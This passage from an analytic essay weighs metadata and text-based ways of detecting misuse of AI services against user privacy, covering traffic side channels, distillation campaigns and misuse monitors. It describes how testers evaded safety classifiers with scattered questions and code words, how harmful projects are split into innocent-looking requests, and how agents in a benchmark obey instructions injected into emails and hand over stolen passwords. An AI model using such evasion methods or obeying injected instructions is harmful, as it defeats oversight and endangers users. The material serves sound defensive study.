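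The researchers needed hardly any software for the health and firearm cases. *MetaPhone* (Mutchler, 2014) describes call patterns among the first 546 participants. One had spoken at length with cardiologists, received calls from a pharmacy, and made short calls to a reporting line for a home heart monitor. Another had called a shop specialising in AR semiautomatic rifles and the customer service line of a company that makes them. The researchers confirmed the heart condition and the rifle from public sources, but left three other cases unconfirmed because asking would have been too intrusive. In one of these, which closely resembled Felten's hypothetical, a woman had a long early-morning call with her sister and two days later made a series of calls to the local Planned Parenthood.

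Two confirmed cases show that such inferences can be right, but not how often they are. The researchers could better check inferences about religion, though only for the 15 participants who had both phoned a religious organisation and stated their religious status on Facebook. Assuming that each participant belonged to the religion they phoned most was right for 11 of them. In a larger study, some errors would come from people who call on someone else's behalf, such as a son arranging his mother's chemotherapy.

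Even so, most people's records contained something sensitive. Of the 546 participants, 57 per cent had at least one call with a health service, 8 per cent with a mental health or family service, and 1 per cent with an oncology practice. The researchers found this after identifying only 18 per cent of the numbers, using free public directories.

They also estimated how far an NSA search could spread. Starting from one number and following two steps, an analyst could reach the records of about 25,000 people, even with only 18 months of history and after excluding national hubs such as voicemail lines. Hubs connect strangers. In the early data, only one pair of participants had phoned each other, yet more than 90 per cent belonged to a single connected network. *MetaPhone* (Mutchler, 2013) reports that T-Mobile's voicemail number alone linked 17.5 per cent of them. Simply multiplying the average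 number of contacts at each step therefore gives an estimate that is too low. Anyone who links AI accounts through a shared network address will have a similar problem at a university or an airport, where strangers share an address.

The volunteers all owned Android phones and had chosen to join a study about surveillance, so they don't represent the American public. Mutchler said so at the time, and declined to put confidence bounds on the estimates of how far searches reach. The researchers had roughly six months of records, far less than the NSA kept, which would tend to make those estimates too low.

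### Unique is not the same as identified

A few entries in a location record can single a person out. In *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues studied 15 months of movements by 1.5 million people, recorded hourly and only as precisely as the spacing of phone masts allowed. Four known places and times were enough to single out 95 per cent of them. Two were enough for some people, and *No silver bullet*, a paper defending the result, says these were probably home and work.

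Making the records coarser reduced uniqueness very little. Uniqueness fell roughly as the one-tenth power of resolution, so making the records ten times coarser would lower it by about a fifth.

In 2015 de Montjoye's group published a similar result for credit cards, finding that four purchases singled out 90 per cent of customers. This result drew much more criticism. In *How to Avoid Reidentification with Proper Anonymization*, Sánchez, Martínez and Domingo-Ferrer (2015) objected that a person who is unique in a sample may match many people outside it. They argued that even someone who is unique in the whole population stays anonymous until an attacker finds another source that connects the record to a name, and that the attacker also has to know the shops, dates and approximate prices, which are hard to collect about a stranger. They also anonymised nearly four million Californian hospital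 records to show that anonymisation can work.

De Montjoye and Pentland (2016) replied in *Response to Comment on “Unique in the shopping mall”* that the hospital data looked nothing like modern datasets, which hold far more detail about each person. Both sides have a point. The press did report uniqueness as if it were identification, but a hospital record with a handful of fields is much easier to blur than months of someone's movements. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* also weakens the objection about samples. Its lowest estimate of the risk was 22 per cent, whereas the UN's Centre for Humanitarian Data accepts no more than 5 per cent.

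An AI provider's log normally includes the account, so nobody needs these methods to identify the user. They matter when a company replaces the account with a random number and calls the log anonymous. If the woman in the booking session shares an office, a colleague may know four times when she used the assistant. If the log records times to the second, those four would very likely identify her random number and reveal all her other sessions. A colleague is a more realistic attacker than a stranger because he already has the outside information that the critics said would be hard to get.

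### How an eavesdropper guesses the topic of a chat

A language model writes its answer one token at a time. Most chatbots stream the answer, which means they send each token, or a small group of tokens, as soon as it is ready. Encryption scrambles the letters but barely changes how many there are. For the encryption that normally protects web traffic, the rule is:

size of encrypted text = size of original text + a constant

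Suppose a chatbot answers "Yes, money laundering is illegal", and each word is one token, as is the comma. Counting the spaces, the tokens are 3, 1, 6, 11, 3 and 8 characters long. If each packet contains one token plus a constant 100 bytes, anyone watching the connection sees packets of 103, 101, 106, 111, 103 and 108 bytes. They can subtract 100 to get the length of each token. The owner of a café's wifi, an internet provider, or a government with access to the provider's cables could do this.

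In 2024 Roy Weiss, Daniel Ayzenshteyn and Yisroel Mirsky trained another language model to write plausible sentences that fit a given sequence of token lengths, which could recover some of the chatbot's words. The web company Cloudflare responded that March by adding text of random length to each token it streamed.

Guessing the topic is less ambitious and works on more services. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) of Microsoft tried it on 28 models. They chose one sensitive topic, the legality of money laundering, and had a model write 100 versions of a question about it. They sent each version 100 times, mixed in with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained classifiers on the sizes and timing of the packets that came back, and tested the classifiers on 20 versions they had never seen.

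McDonald and Bar Or scored the classifiers on how well they ranked target conversations above ordinary ones, with 100 per cent meaning a perfect ranking. The best classifier scored above 97 per cent for 17 of the 28 models. The lowest score was 71 per cent, for one of Amazon's models. Packet sizes were usually enough without the timing.

Money laundering was a common topic in this test, but it would be rare in real traffic. McDonald and Bar Or therefore projected the results to one conversation about money laundering per 10,000 ordinary ones. At that rate, they estimated that for the same 17 models an eavesdropper could catch a fifth of the money-laundering conversations without flagging any others (100 per cent precision).

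The test was too small to support a projected precision of 100 per cent. That figure comes from a test in which the classifier raised no false alarms, but the published figures imply that the test set held only about 2,300 ordinary questions. For four of the models, projected precision drops from 100 to 10.5 per cent when the eavesdropper tries to catch half the target conversations instead of a fifth. A single false alarm in 2,300 would produce that drop. A classifier with a true false-positive rate of one in 2,300 could easily get through the test without an error. In real traffic, with one target for every 10,000 ordinary conversations, it would raise about four false alarms per target and catch only a fifth of the targets, so its precision would be below 5 per cent. McDonald and Bar Or do warn that these figures are extrapolations.

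The topic was also narrow. A hundred ways of asking whether money laundering is illegal will get very similar answers, and "political dissent" would be much harder to recognise. However, an eavesdropper who watches one person for months can wait for several flags before acting. In a larger test of one model, with 121,111 recorded conversations, the classifiers kept improving as the training data grew. Bulk surveillance by topic is unproven, but the method already looks useful against someone the eavesdropper has a reason to watch.

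### What padding costs

McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences.

| Defence | How it works | Score before and after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | Adds text of random length to each piece | 97.5% to 92.9% | Slightly larger packets |
| Batching | Sends five tokens at a time | 98.2% to 94.8% | Text appears in bursts |
| Packet injection | Mixes in fake packets at random intervals | 98.1% to 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

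These scores are for versions of GPT-4o mini, on which the defences worked less well than on most models. For most of the other models tested, sending tokens in batches of five removed most of the risk. Padding every packet to the same size and sending packets at a fixed rate would protect users better, but it uses a lot of bandwidth and slows the answer down.

A fall of four or five points can be enough to spoil a search for a rare topic. In the main test, the attack scored 93.4 per cent against Microsoft's version of GPT-4o mini, but its projected precision was only 1.5 per cent when it caught a fifth of the targets. The comparison is rough because the padding test used newly collected data. McDonald and Bar Or thought that padding probably made the attack impractical with current methods.

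The researchers began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI had fixed the problem by the end of August, Mistral fixed it in September, and Microsoft fixed it in October for the models it hosts on Azure. Some other companies declined to act, and several never replied. All the main results predate the fixes.

### Agent traffic

An agent sends many requests for one job, which gives an eavesdropper more traffic to analyse. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) describes a two-step attack. The attacker first runs known agents and records their encrypted traffic patterns, then uses those patterns to recognise which agents a particular person uses. Over time, the attacker can infer the person's traits by combining this record of use with a table of how strongly each agent is associated with traits of its users. For example, someone who regularly uses an agent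 for visa applications is probably an immigrant or an immigration lawyer. The method resembles the phone study's, with specialised agents in place of cardiologists and gun shops.

Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, tested whether traffic can reveal what a team of agents is working on. Teams of two to five agents carried out ten kinds of task, including bug fixing, contract analysis and clinical reasoning. A classifier identified the kind of task correctly 85 to 86 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. When the researchers removed every measure of size, leaving mainly the rhythm of the work, it was still correct 54 to 59 per cent of the time. With traffic from only one agent in the team, it was correct 67 to 78 per cent of the time.

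These numbers would be lower outside the laboratory. The classifier only had to choose among ten known kinds of task, and it was given the start and end of each job. All the agents used the same small model on a local server. Accuracy fell to 52 per cent when the classifier was trained on teams with a central planner and tested on teams without one, or the reverse. We can also conclude little from the experiment about the commercial providers that now pad their streams.

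### Which log fields give away content

An eavesdropper sees the size and timing of every packet. A log that follows OpenTelemetry's defaults has only totals for each request, so nobody could use the token-length method on it to reconstruct an answer. That would change if a company also logged the size of each streamed piece, for example to investigate slow responses, because the log would then contain the same sequence of token lengths that an eavesdropper sees in unpadded traffic.

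Totals can still reveal some content. Tianchen Zhang, Gururaj Saileshwar and David Lie showed in 2024 that the number of output tokens can indicate which language a model translated into, or which label it chose in a classification task. They estimated the count from response time, but a log records it exactly. If a hospital asked a model to label scan reports either "clear" or "possible malignancy, refer urgently", the second label would use more tokens, so the output count would reveal which label each patient's report received.

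Input counts may be more revealing than output counts. Pouryousef and colleagues also sent 60 prompts in six categories to ten models. A classifier using only the request traffic, which mostly reflects prompt length, picked the right category 52 per cent of the time, against 17 per cent by chance. Accuracy was 37 per cent using the total volume of the response and 55 per cent using its detailed timing, which a log doesn't need to include. These figures are rough because each category had only ten prompts.

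Someone who already has a list of candidate documents may be able to identify the right one by checking each against an exact count, as they could with a hash. In the booking session, the input count jumps by about the length of the referral letter after the assistant opens it. If the clinic uses a few standard letters, an employee with copies could compare their lengths with the jump and work out which one the woman received.

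Rounding request sizes makes it harder to tell what kind of request someone made, but not always impossible. In the test by Pouryousef and colleagues, the median request was 1,388 bytes for summaries, 283 for technical explanations, 147 for logic problems, 131 for code, 96 for adversarial requests and 78 for mathematics. Rounding each median up to the next power of two puts logic problems and code together at 256 bytes, and adversarial requests and mathematics together at 128. Summaries and technical explanations are still distinct, at 2,048 and 512. Merging all six would require a single band running up to 2,048 bytes, which would make the count so coarse that it was hardly worth storing.

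| Field | What it can expose | Safer version | What the company loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | The person's identity | A random number, changed every month | Links between sessions in different months |
| Exact time | Which row belongs to someone whose habits are known | The hour | The order of events within the hour, unless a sequence number keeps it |
| Input tokens | The kind of task, or a match with a known document | Rounded to a power of two | The exact cost of each request |
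| Output tokens | The language, or a choice among a few fixed answers | Rounded, or answers of equal length | The exact cost of each request |
| Size and time of each streamed piece | The topic, and possibly the words | Total duration only | Detail about stalls |
| Tool names in order | What the agent did, and often why | Broad types, such as "read" and "write" | The difference between booking a visit and emptying a mailbox |

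Rounding token counts has little downside. A rounded count can be nearly twice the true one, which is too inaccurate for billing, but the provider can keep an exact monthly total for each account and round only the counts for individual requests. For a busy account, the monthly total reveals little about any single conversation.

Tool names are the hardest field to give up. Pouryousef and colleagues had to infer the task from timing, whereas the log lists the steps. A single name like `book_oncology_visit` can reveal the whole task. But without the names, an overseer could not tell an agent that books appointments from one that forwards a user's entire mailbox to a stranger.

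## What misuse can be found from metadata alone

Metadata works best for detecting misuse that needs scale. A spammer has to send thousands of messages, and a company that copies a rival's AI model has to collect a huge number of its answers. Both need many accounts or a lot of traffic, which an overseer can measure without reading any conversations. Metadata is less useful for detecting someone who wants a single dangerous answer, because the metadata from that conversation can look like that of any other.

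### Signals that need no text

Some signals are available before an account does anything. WhatsApp depends on these signals because its end-to-end encryption lets only the sender and recipient read messages. According to WhatsApp's *Stopping Abuse* (2019), the service checks whether someone has recently abused a similar phone number, and whether the network behind a registration has a suspicious history. It made roughly a fifth of its bans at registration. AI providers that charge for access also have payment records, so they can link accounts that share a card. A shared network address is weaker evidence of a link, since strangers often share one.

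Other signals come from behaviour. An account that tries to send 100 messages in 15 seconds, five minutes after registering, almost certainly belongs to a spammer. WhatsApp also looks for signs of human use that automated software may not produce, such as the "typing" indicator. On an AI service, accounts that start and stop together, or work all night without a pause, are probably run by a program. An account that jumps from ten requests a day to ten thousand may have a new owner or have been stolen, or it may belong to a developer whose product has just launched.

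Detecting repeated requests is a borderline case, because a program has to process the prompts, at least briefly, to notice that 500 accounts keep sending variations of one. The provider can then discard the text and keep a hash of each prompt. But changing one word changes an ordinary hash completely, so finding near-copies requires a fingerprint that changes only slightly when the text does. Exact token counts are a cruder substitute that needs no stored text. They work because prompts built on one template have similar lengths, and rounding the counts to protect users removes much of this signal.

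### How signals become a risk score

Most signals are weak on their own, so services combine them. A simple method starts with the odds that any new account is abusive. For each signal present, it multiplies those odds by how many times more common the signal is among abusive accounts than among honest ones.

In an invented example, 1 in 1,000 new accounts is abusive, which is odds of 1 to 999. Heavy use on the first day is 10 times as common among abusive accounts as among others, an address shared with dozens of other accounts is 5 times as common, and a card shared with a banned account is 40 times as common. Heavy use alone gives odds of 10 to 999, or a 1 per cent chance of abuse. All three signals together give odds of 2,000 to 999, or a 67 per cent chance.

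Multiplying is valid only if the signals are independent within each group. Colleagues at a small firm may share both a card and an address, so one banned colleague could set off both signals for everyone there. If the address adds no information once the card is known, the odds fall to 400 to 999, a probability of 29 per cent.

A trained model can learn such overlaps from past cases. WhatsApp's models weigh hundreds of factors, which helps in ambiguous cases. A new account that messages dozens of people who don't have it in their contacts could belong to a spammer, or to someone telling friends about a new number. To tell these apart, WhatsApp looks at how suspicious the registration was. The models' weakness is that they learn from accounts WhatsApp has already banned, so they are best at finding more of the same abuse.

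In early 2019 WhatsApp was banning over two million accounts a month, out of 1.5 billion users, and more than three quarters of the banned accounts had no recent complaint from a user. This is good evidence that a service can act against spam on a large scale without reading messages. The figures don't measure how much spam got through or how many bans were wrong. If 1 per cent were wrong, WhatsApp would have been banning over 20,000 innocent people a month, though some would have regained their accounts on appeal.

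A service can sometimes limit an activity instead of scoring accounts for likely misuse. heise online's *WhatsApp fights spam* describes a plan to cap how many messages an account can send each month to people who don't reply. WhatsApp wouldn't have to decide whether a sender is a spammer, and an innocent sender who hit the cap would lose much less than one who was banned.

### Which abuses online services find this way

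Pfefferkorn (2022), in *Content-Oblivious Trust and Safety Techniques*, surveyed online services about how they detect abuse. Thirteen people answered, for services ranging from a discussion site with 2,000 monthly users to WhatsApp. Nine said their service used metadata, and all nine of those services used network addresses, account names and the rate of activity. She also asked all 13 people which technique they found most useful against each kind of abuse.

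| Abuse | Services using metadata against it (of 9) | Metadata most useful | Content scanning most useful | User reports most useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 9 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Bots | 9 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Phishing and malware | 8 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Child sexual abuse images | 8 | 0 | 7 | 2 |
| Harassment | 5 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Hate speech | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Self-harm | 1 | 0 | 2 | 6 |

Metadata worked well against abuse that can be recognised from behaviour alone, such as bots. It worked less well against hate speech, which depends entirely on what someone writes. Child abuse images fall in between, since eight services used metadata against them but none considered it the best method. Several respondents said they used metadata to choose what human moderators should review, so even a "yes" in the second column may mean that someone reads the content afterwards.

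The survey is small, and most respondents worked for large American companies. Pfefferkorn didn't define "most useful", so some respondents may have thought of accuracy and others of cost. Her definition of metadata included profile pictures and earlier complaints, which an AI log wouldn't normally contain.

Pfefferkorn concluded that services can fight most abuse without being able to read everything. This conclusion applies poorly to AI assistants because it relies heavily on user reports. Someone who receives a threatening message can report it, but nobody else is in the conversation when a user asks a chatbot to write the threat, and the victim may never learn that a chatbot was involved.

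### Copied models

The clearest AI cases involve distillation, training one model on the answers of another. Developers do this legitimately with their own models, but a rival can use it to copy a model without permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

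That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy developer could easily produce. The accounts looked suspicious mainly in combination. DeepSeek's campaign was the smallest, at about 150,000 exchanges, but its accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic. MiniMax's was the largest, at over 13 million. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Model names and request counts alone would show that change.

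Anthropic used the structure and subject of the prompts as well as metadata. Metadata seems to have been most useful for identifying who was responsible. The company says request metadata led it to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic didn't publish the records. If the claim is right, a provider could also use the same fields to identify a dissident who had signed up under a false name.

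OpenAI's case depended less on traffic volume. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) reports that OpenAI found 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users over two days in July, an average of four each, which is too few for any sensible rate limit to stop. The users all copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and asked the model to write it out in plain text. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* dates the earliest activity to the first week of July, and the company did not fully stop the campaign until 28 July, when it had grown to 15,000 users. OpenAI linked a core group of them to Moonshot without giving technical evidence. It then tightened sign-up, expanded network monitoring and fixed the bug that had let users extract the reasoning.

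Copiers have adapted to these signals. Anthropic found a reseller network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copiers' requests with those of unrelated customers. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, describes resellers that automatically hide user metadata, and software that switches to another route when a provider blocks one. The agencies tell providers to look for accounts that use far more than their subscription would suggest, run at the maximum from the first day, or handle as much traffic as a large company.

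Another proposal is for AI developers, cloud hosts and resellers to compare records, because a campaign spread over five companies may look small to each. This would probably help, but it would pool records about customers, most of whom have done nothing wrong.

The copying continued after the accounts were found. By September Anthropic said it had disrupted attacks from seven China-based labs, with the largest linked to Alibaba, according to ThePrint. The next month, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported that new methods had cut the amount of data that copiers collected by around 90 to 99 per cent. Metadata probably accounts for only part of this reduction. 许 (2026) explains in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* that Anthropic stopped new API accounts from editing the history the model works from, ran a classifier to catch attempts to extract its reasoning,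 and set tighter usage limits for accounts that kept trying. It also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of an attack starting.

### What a cloud host can see

A company that rents out computing power may never see a customer's prompts, but it can see how heavily its chips are being used. Researchers have studied whether this is enough to detect the training of an AI model, because some proposed rules would require developers to report or stop large training runs. In training, the model produces an output, and then a second step, called a backward pass, calculates how to adjust the model. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as producing the output, so training leaves a trace in the chip's power use.

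Early work on the problem was meant to improve efficiency rather than oversight. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) gave researchers processor, memory and file-system records so that computing centres could match jobs to hardware. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) reports that classifiers trained on such data told AI jobs apart with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs, but warns that the results may not apply to large commercial systems.

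*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested jobs that were disguised, unlike those above. Rahman and Tajdari took nine readings a second from graphics chips, including power, temperature and memory use, during 1,404 runs of training, ordinary model use and other computing. Their classifier had a recall of 98.9 per cent for training and a false-positive rate of 3.06 per cent, and it needed about five seconds of readings.

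The researchers then spent five rounds trying to fool the classifier, for example by slowing the chip, adding idle time, or imitating cryptocurrency mining. Its average accuracy on kinds of disguise absent from its training data was 95.2 per cent, or 92.2 per cent when they included disguises designed with knowledge of earlier classifiers. For 5 of the 20 kinds, it detected less than 90 per cent of the runs, and accuracy on the hardest workloads ranged from 43 to 87 per cent. The method also assumes that nobody tampers with the readings, which is reasonable when the suspect is a cloud customer but much less so when the suspect owns the chips.

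The numerical precision of a customer's computations doesn't reliably show a host whether the customer is training a model or running one. Developers once trained models at higher precision than they needed to run them, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that some now train large models at low precision.

Training made up 62 per cent of the runs in Rahman and Tajdari's collection. If training were 1 per cent of a cloud host's jobs and the error rates stayed the same, only about a quarter of the jobs flagged as training would really be training. The host could ask those customers what they were doing, but it couldn't treat a flag as proof.

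Distinguishing training from other use also doesn't separate harmful use from harmless use. A model writing a company's security tests may put the same load on a chip as a model breaking into a hospital's network. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists whether a host's records can reveal malicious cyber activity as an unsolved question. It also notes that customers can split their work across accounts and providers, as the copiers did.

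### Different purposes, same metadata

Suppose a security engineer and a criminal each use an agent to look for weaknesses in web servers running the same software. The engineer has permission to test her employer's server and the criminal has no permission, but both agents run for six hours, call the same tools at the same rate and get the same errors. An overseer can't tell from this metadata which agent's work is authorized. If the log includes web addresses, the overseer could at least ask the server's owner, but the addresses reveal much more than token counts do.

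A novelist and a stalker are even harder to tell apart. Both may spend twenty minutes on a Tuesday evening asking how someone could find out where a woman has moved. Neither needs a second account or will exceed a rate limit, and the stalker may have been a customer for longer and have a cleaner record.

An account's good history may also belong to someone other than the person now using it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals linked to the hacking group ShinyHunters who stole AI access keys from a company's software suppliers and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. To the provider, these requests appeared to come from the key's rightful owner. A change in network address or request volume might have exposed the thieves, but three weeks is a long time for such a change to go unnoticed.

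Checking a customer's profession would not fully solve this either. In another of Anthropic's cases, an attacker claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies that he was also extorting. If the claim was true, he could have shown a provider real evidence that he was a security researcher.

### When one conversation in 100,000 is harmful

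Metadata can still be useful when it can't settle a case, because it can narrow down which conversations a program reads. How much this helps depends on precision, the share of flagged conversations that are harmful:

precision = (p × r) / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of all conversations that are harmful, r is recall and f is the false-positive rate.

The numbers in this example are assumed. A provider handles 100 million conversations a day, of which 1,000 (1 in 100,000) are harmful. A text classifier catches 90 per cent of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones. That false-positive rate is realistic for a narrow task, since 许 reports a rate below 0.1 per cent for Anthropic's classifier against reasoning extraction. A metadata filter catches 50 per cent of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones.

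If the two make their errors independently, the recall of the combination is the product of their recalls (0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45), and its false-positive rate is the product of their false-positive rates (0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001).

| Design | Harmful conversations caught | False alarms | Precision | Conversations whose text a program reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata filter alone | 500 | About 1 million | 0.05% | None |
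| Text classifier on everything | 900 | About 100,000 | 0.9% | 100 million |
| Metadata filter, then text classifier | 450 | About 1,000 | 31% | About 1 million |

The metadata filter's flags are not grounds for banning anyone, since about 1,999 of every 2,000 are wrong. Running the filter before the text classifier keeps 99 per cent of conversations from being read and removes 99 per cent of the false alarms, but it also misses half of what the classifier would have caught. This tradeoff may be good for spam or copied models, where an overseer who misses one conversation can catch many later ones, but it is bad for help with a biological weapon, where a single missed conversation could be a catastrophe.

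The metadata filter and the text classifier are unlikely to make errors independently. For example, a professional security tester may run an agent at high speed through the night, which looks odd in the metadata, and ask about breaking into servers, which looks bad in the text. If many of the conversations the filter sends to the classifier are like this, the classifier's false-positive rate among them might be 2 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent. The provider would then get about 20,000 false alarms, and precision would fall from 31 per cent to about 2 per cent.

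In the worst case, the filter passes every harmless conversation that the classifier wrongly flags. All 100,000 false alarms would then remain, and precision would be lower than with the classifier alone. The number of harmful conversations caught can vary much less. With these recalls, it must be between 400 and 500, however much the misses overlap. A provider deciding whether to use a filter should therefore measure false alarms among the conversations the filter passes, not multiply two rates from separate tests.

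Errors also repeat from day to day. The filter would keep flagging the same night-shift workers and people who hide their network addresses, so a small group would have their conversations read repeatedly. It would also keep missing the same careful stalker, so a recall of 50 per cent does not mean that he has an even chance of being caught each day.

Measuring how many cases the filter misses also requires reading many more conversations. In the example, the filter leaves 500 harmful conversations among 99 million that nobody reads. If the provider checked a random million of these, it would double the number of conversations it reads, and the sample would contain about five harmful ones on average. The text classifier would flag four or five of those, along with about 1,000 harmless conversations.

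## What reading the text adds in detecting misuse

AI companies already run text classifiers on live traffic. A classifier can read a single exchange (one request and its answer), a whole session, or everything an account has done over several weeks. Reading more can catch misuse that would otherwise be missed, but it exposes more text and doesn't always make the classifier more accurate.

### Judging one exchange

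Anthropic has published the most detail about its classifiers, which screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version, in which one program read the user's request and another read the model's answer. Together, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 conversations.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways that testers got past a system that checked requests and answers separately. They scattered a forbidden question through a long, harmless text, which the program reading the request passed, or they had the model answer in code words that the program reading the answer could not interpret. Some codes make sense only alongside the request that set them up. Anthropic therefore switched to a single classifier that reads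 the answer together with the request, while the model is still writing.

Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries to the old system and 2 in 226,000 queries to the new one. The new rate is about half the old one, but the difference could be luck, because the old rate would have produced only about four weaknesses in 226,000 queries. The code words are better evidence for reading both halves.

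The new classifier needed 50 per cent more computing than the old pair. To reduce this, Cunningham and colleagues put a lightweight filter in front of it, which uses the numbers the model computes as it works instead of the text. In a trial on a month of real traffic, the filter passed about 5.5 per cent of exchanges to the full classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05 per cent for refusal. Anthropic estimates that the system adds about 1 per cent to computing. Testers spent an estimated 1,700 hours on this version and found one serious weakness.

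At that rate, a provider handling 100 million requests a day would refuse 50,000 of them. Nearly all of the refused requests would be harmless, because few people ask for help with such weapons. But a wrongly refused user loses only one answer, and the provider doesn't have to store the text or have anyone read it.

Error rates also depend on where the company sets the threshold. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones would get through. After Amazon researchers found a way round the cybersecurity classifier, Anthropic trained a new version that blocked their method over 99 per cent of the time but also flagged more routine coding.

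Anthropic blocked almost everything in biology at launch. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the safeguards cut Fable 5's score on a test of graduate-level science from 93.18 to 55.56 per cent. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* reports Anthropic's figure that the safeguards sent users to a weaker model in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions, but that is an average over all users, and biologists must have hit the block constantly. By August, a retrained classifier had cut these diversions in biology by about 85 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The company says the new version still generally catches harmful requests, but it doesn't report what share of them either version catches.

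Even a classifier that understood every word would make some errors. Anthropic says that whether much security work is legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing it and with what authorization. The text contains only the user's claims about this, and both the security engineer and the criminal in the earlier example could claim to have permission.

### Following a whole session

Someone can also split a harmful project into requests that each look harmless. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) cites the man who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. He had asked ChatGPT, among other things, whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) split 253 harmful agent tasks into an average of six requests each, and used three safety classifiers to check that every request looked harmless on its own.

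In 2025, Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues proposed a "sequential monitor" for this problem. Each time the user sends a message or a tool returns a result, the monitor rereads all messages and results so far and estimates the probability that they serve a harmful goal. It does not read the agent's replies. Chen and colleagues reported that it worked well even with cheap models.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitor configurations, including Chen's prompts, on about 6,200 agent transcripts. The transcripts cover two kinds of misuse. In one, the user splits a harmful project into 3 to 13 requests. In the other, an outsider plants an instruction in something the agent reads, such as an email, and the agent may obey it as if it came from the user.

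| Transcripts | Number |
|---|---|
| Split requests: harmful projects and harmless counterparts | 1,165 |
| Split requests: the same harmful projects with harmless requests mixed in | 582 |
| Split requests: the agent refuses partway through | 1,644 |
| Injected instructions: the agent obeys in two-thirds and ignores them in one-third | 2,828 |

Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor by its view, cadence and score. The view is the material the monitor receives, such as the current message or everything so far. The cadence is when it rates that material, for example after every message or only after the agent's messages. The score is its rating of how suspicious the material is, usually from 1 to 10, and the monitor raises a flag when the score reaches a chosen threshold.

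They also checked whether each flag came at a useful time. A flag is on time if it falls within the harm window, which opens when the agent first commits to doing something harmful and closes when it carries out the final goal. In one transcript, the agent drafts a deceptive email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, and passes the stolen passwords to the attacker at message 68. The window runs from message 25 to message 68, so a flag at message 14 is early and a flag at message 71 is late.

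The median window was 10 messages for split requests and 2 for injected instructions. In those two messages, the agent typically says what it will do and then does it. A provider that reviews stored logs overnight would always be too late to stop the action, however much text it kept, so prevention requires a monitor that reads messages as the agent works.

### What the 17 configurations found

The researchers measured overall accuracy by AUC, the probability that a monitor scores a random harmful transcript above a random harmless one. A perfect monitor has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. These are the results for four configurations running on Google's Gemma 4 model. The "caught" columns are for a false-positive rate of up to 10 per cent, and "in window" is the share of harmful transcripts first flagged inside the harm window.

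| What the monitor sees and judges | Split: AUC | Split: caught | Split: in window | Injected: AUC | Injected: caught | Injected: in window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current message; the agent's action | 0.90 | 78% | 33% | 0.92 | 82% | 62% |
| Everything so far; the conversation's content | 0.96 | 96% | 17% | 0.52 | None possible | None possible |
| Everything so far; the agent's action | 0.95 | 94% | 43% | 0.99 | Over 99% | 95% |
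| Passages selected from everything so far; the agent's behaviour | 0.95 | 93% | 50% | 0.99 | Over 99% | 90% |

Comparing the first and third rows shows most cleanly what a wider view adds, because both monitors judge the agent's action. Seeing everything so far cut the share of missed split-request projects from 22 to 6 per cent. It also raised AUC on split requests by 0.02 to 0.07 for all nine models run in both configurations.

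That gain is smaller than one might expect from split requests, since the narrow monitor already did well. It probably did well because most of these projects contained at least one step that looked bad by itself. When Pramod and colleagues had a model label the transcripts, it found a concretely harmful action in 1,059 of the 1,164 harmful ones. A wider view would probably help more with a project in which every step looked innocent.

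All 17 configurations read text, and even the narrowest reads the agent's current message, so the study cannot show whether metadata alone would be enough. Testing that would require running a monitor on only the tool names, times and token counts from the same transcripts.

The accuracy is also less impressive than the AUC figures suggest. At a false-positive rate of 10 per cent, a large provider would get far more false alarms than real detections, because misuse is so rare. When the researchers lowered the limit to 2 per cent, no threshold could meet it for five of the six combinations in the first three rows.

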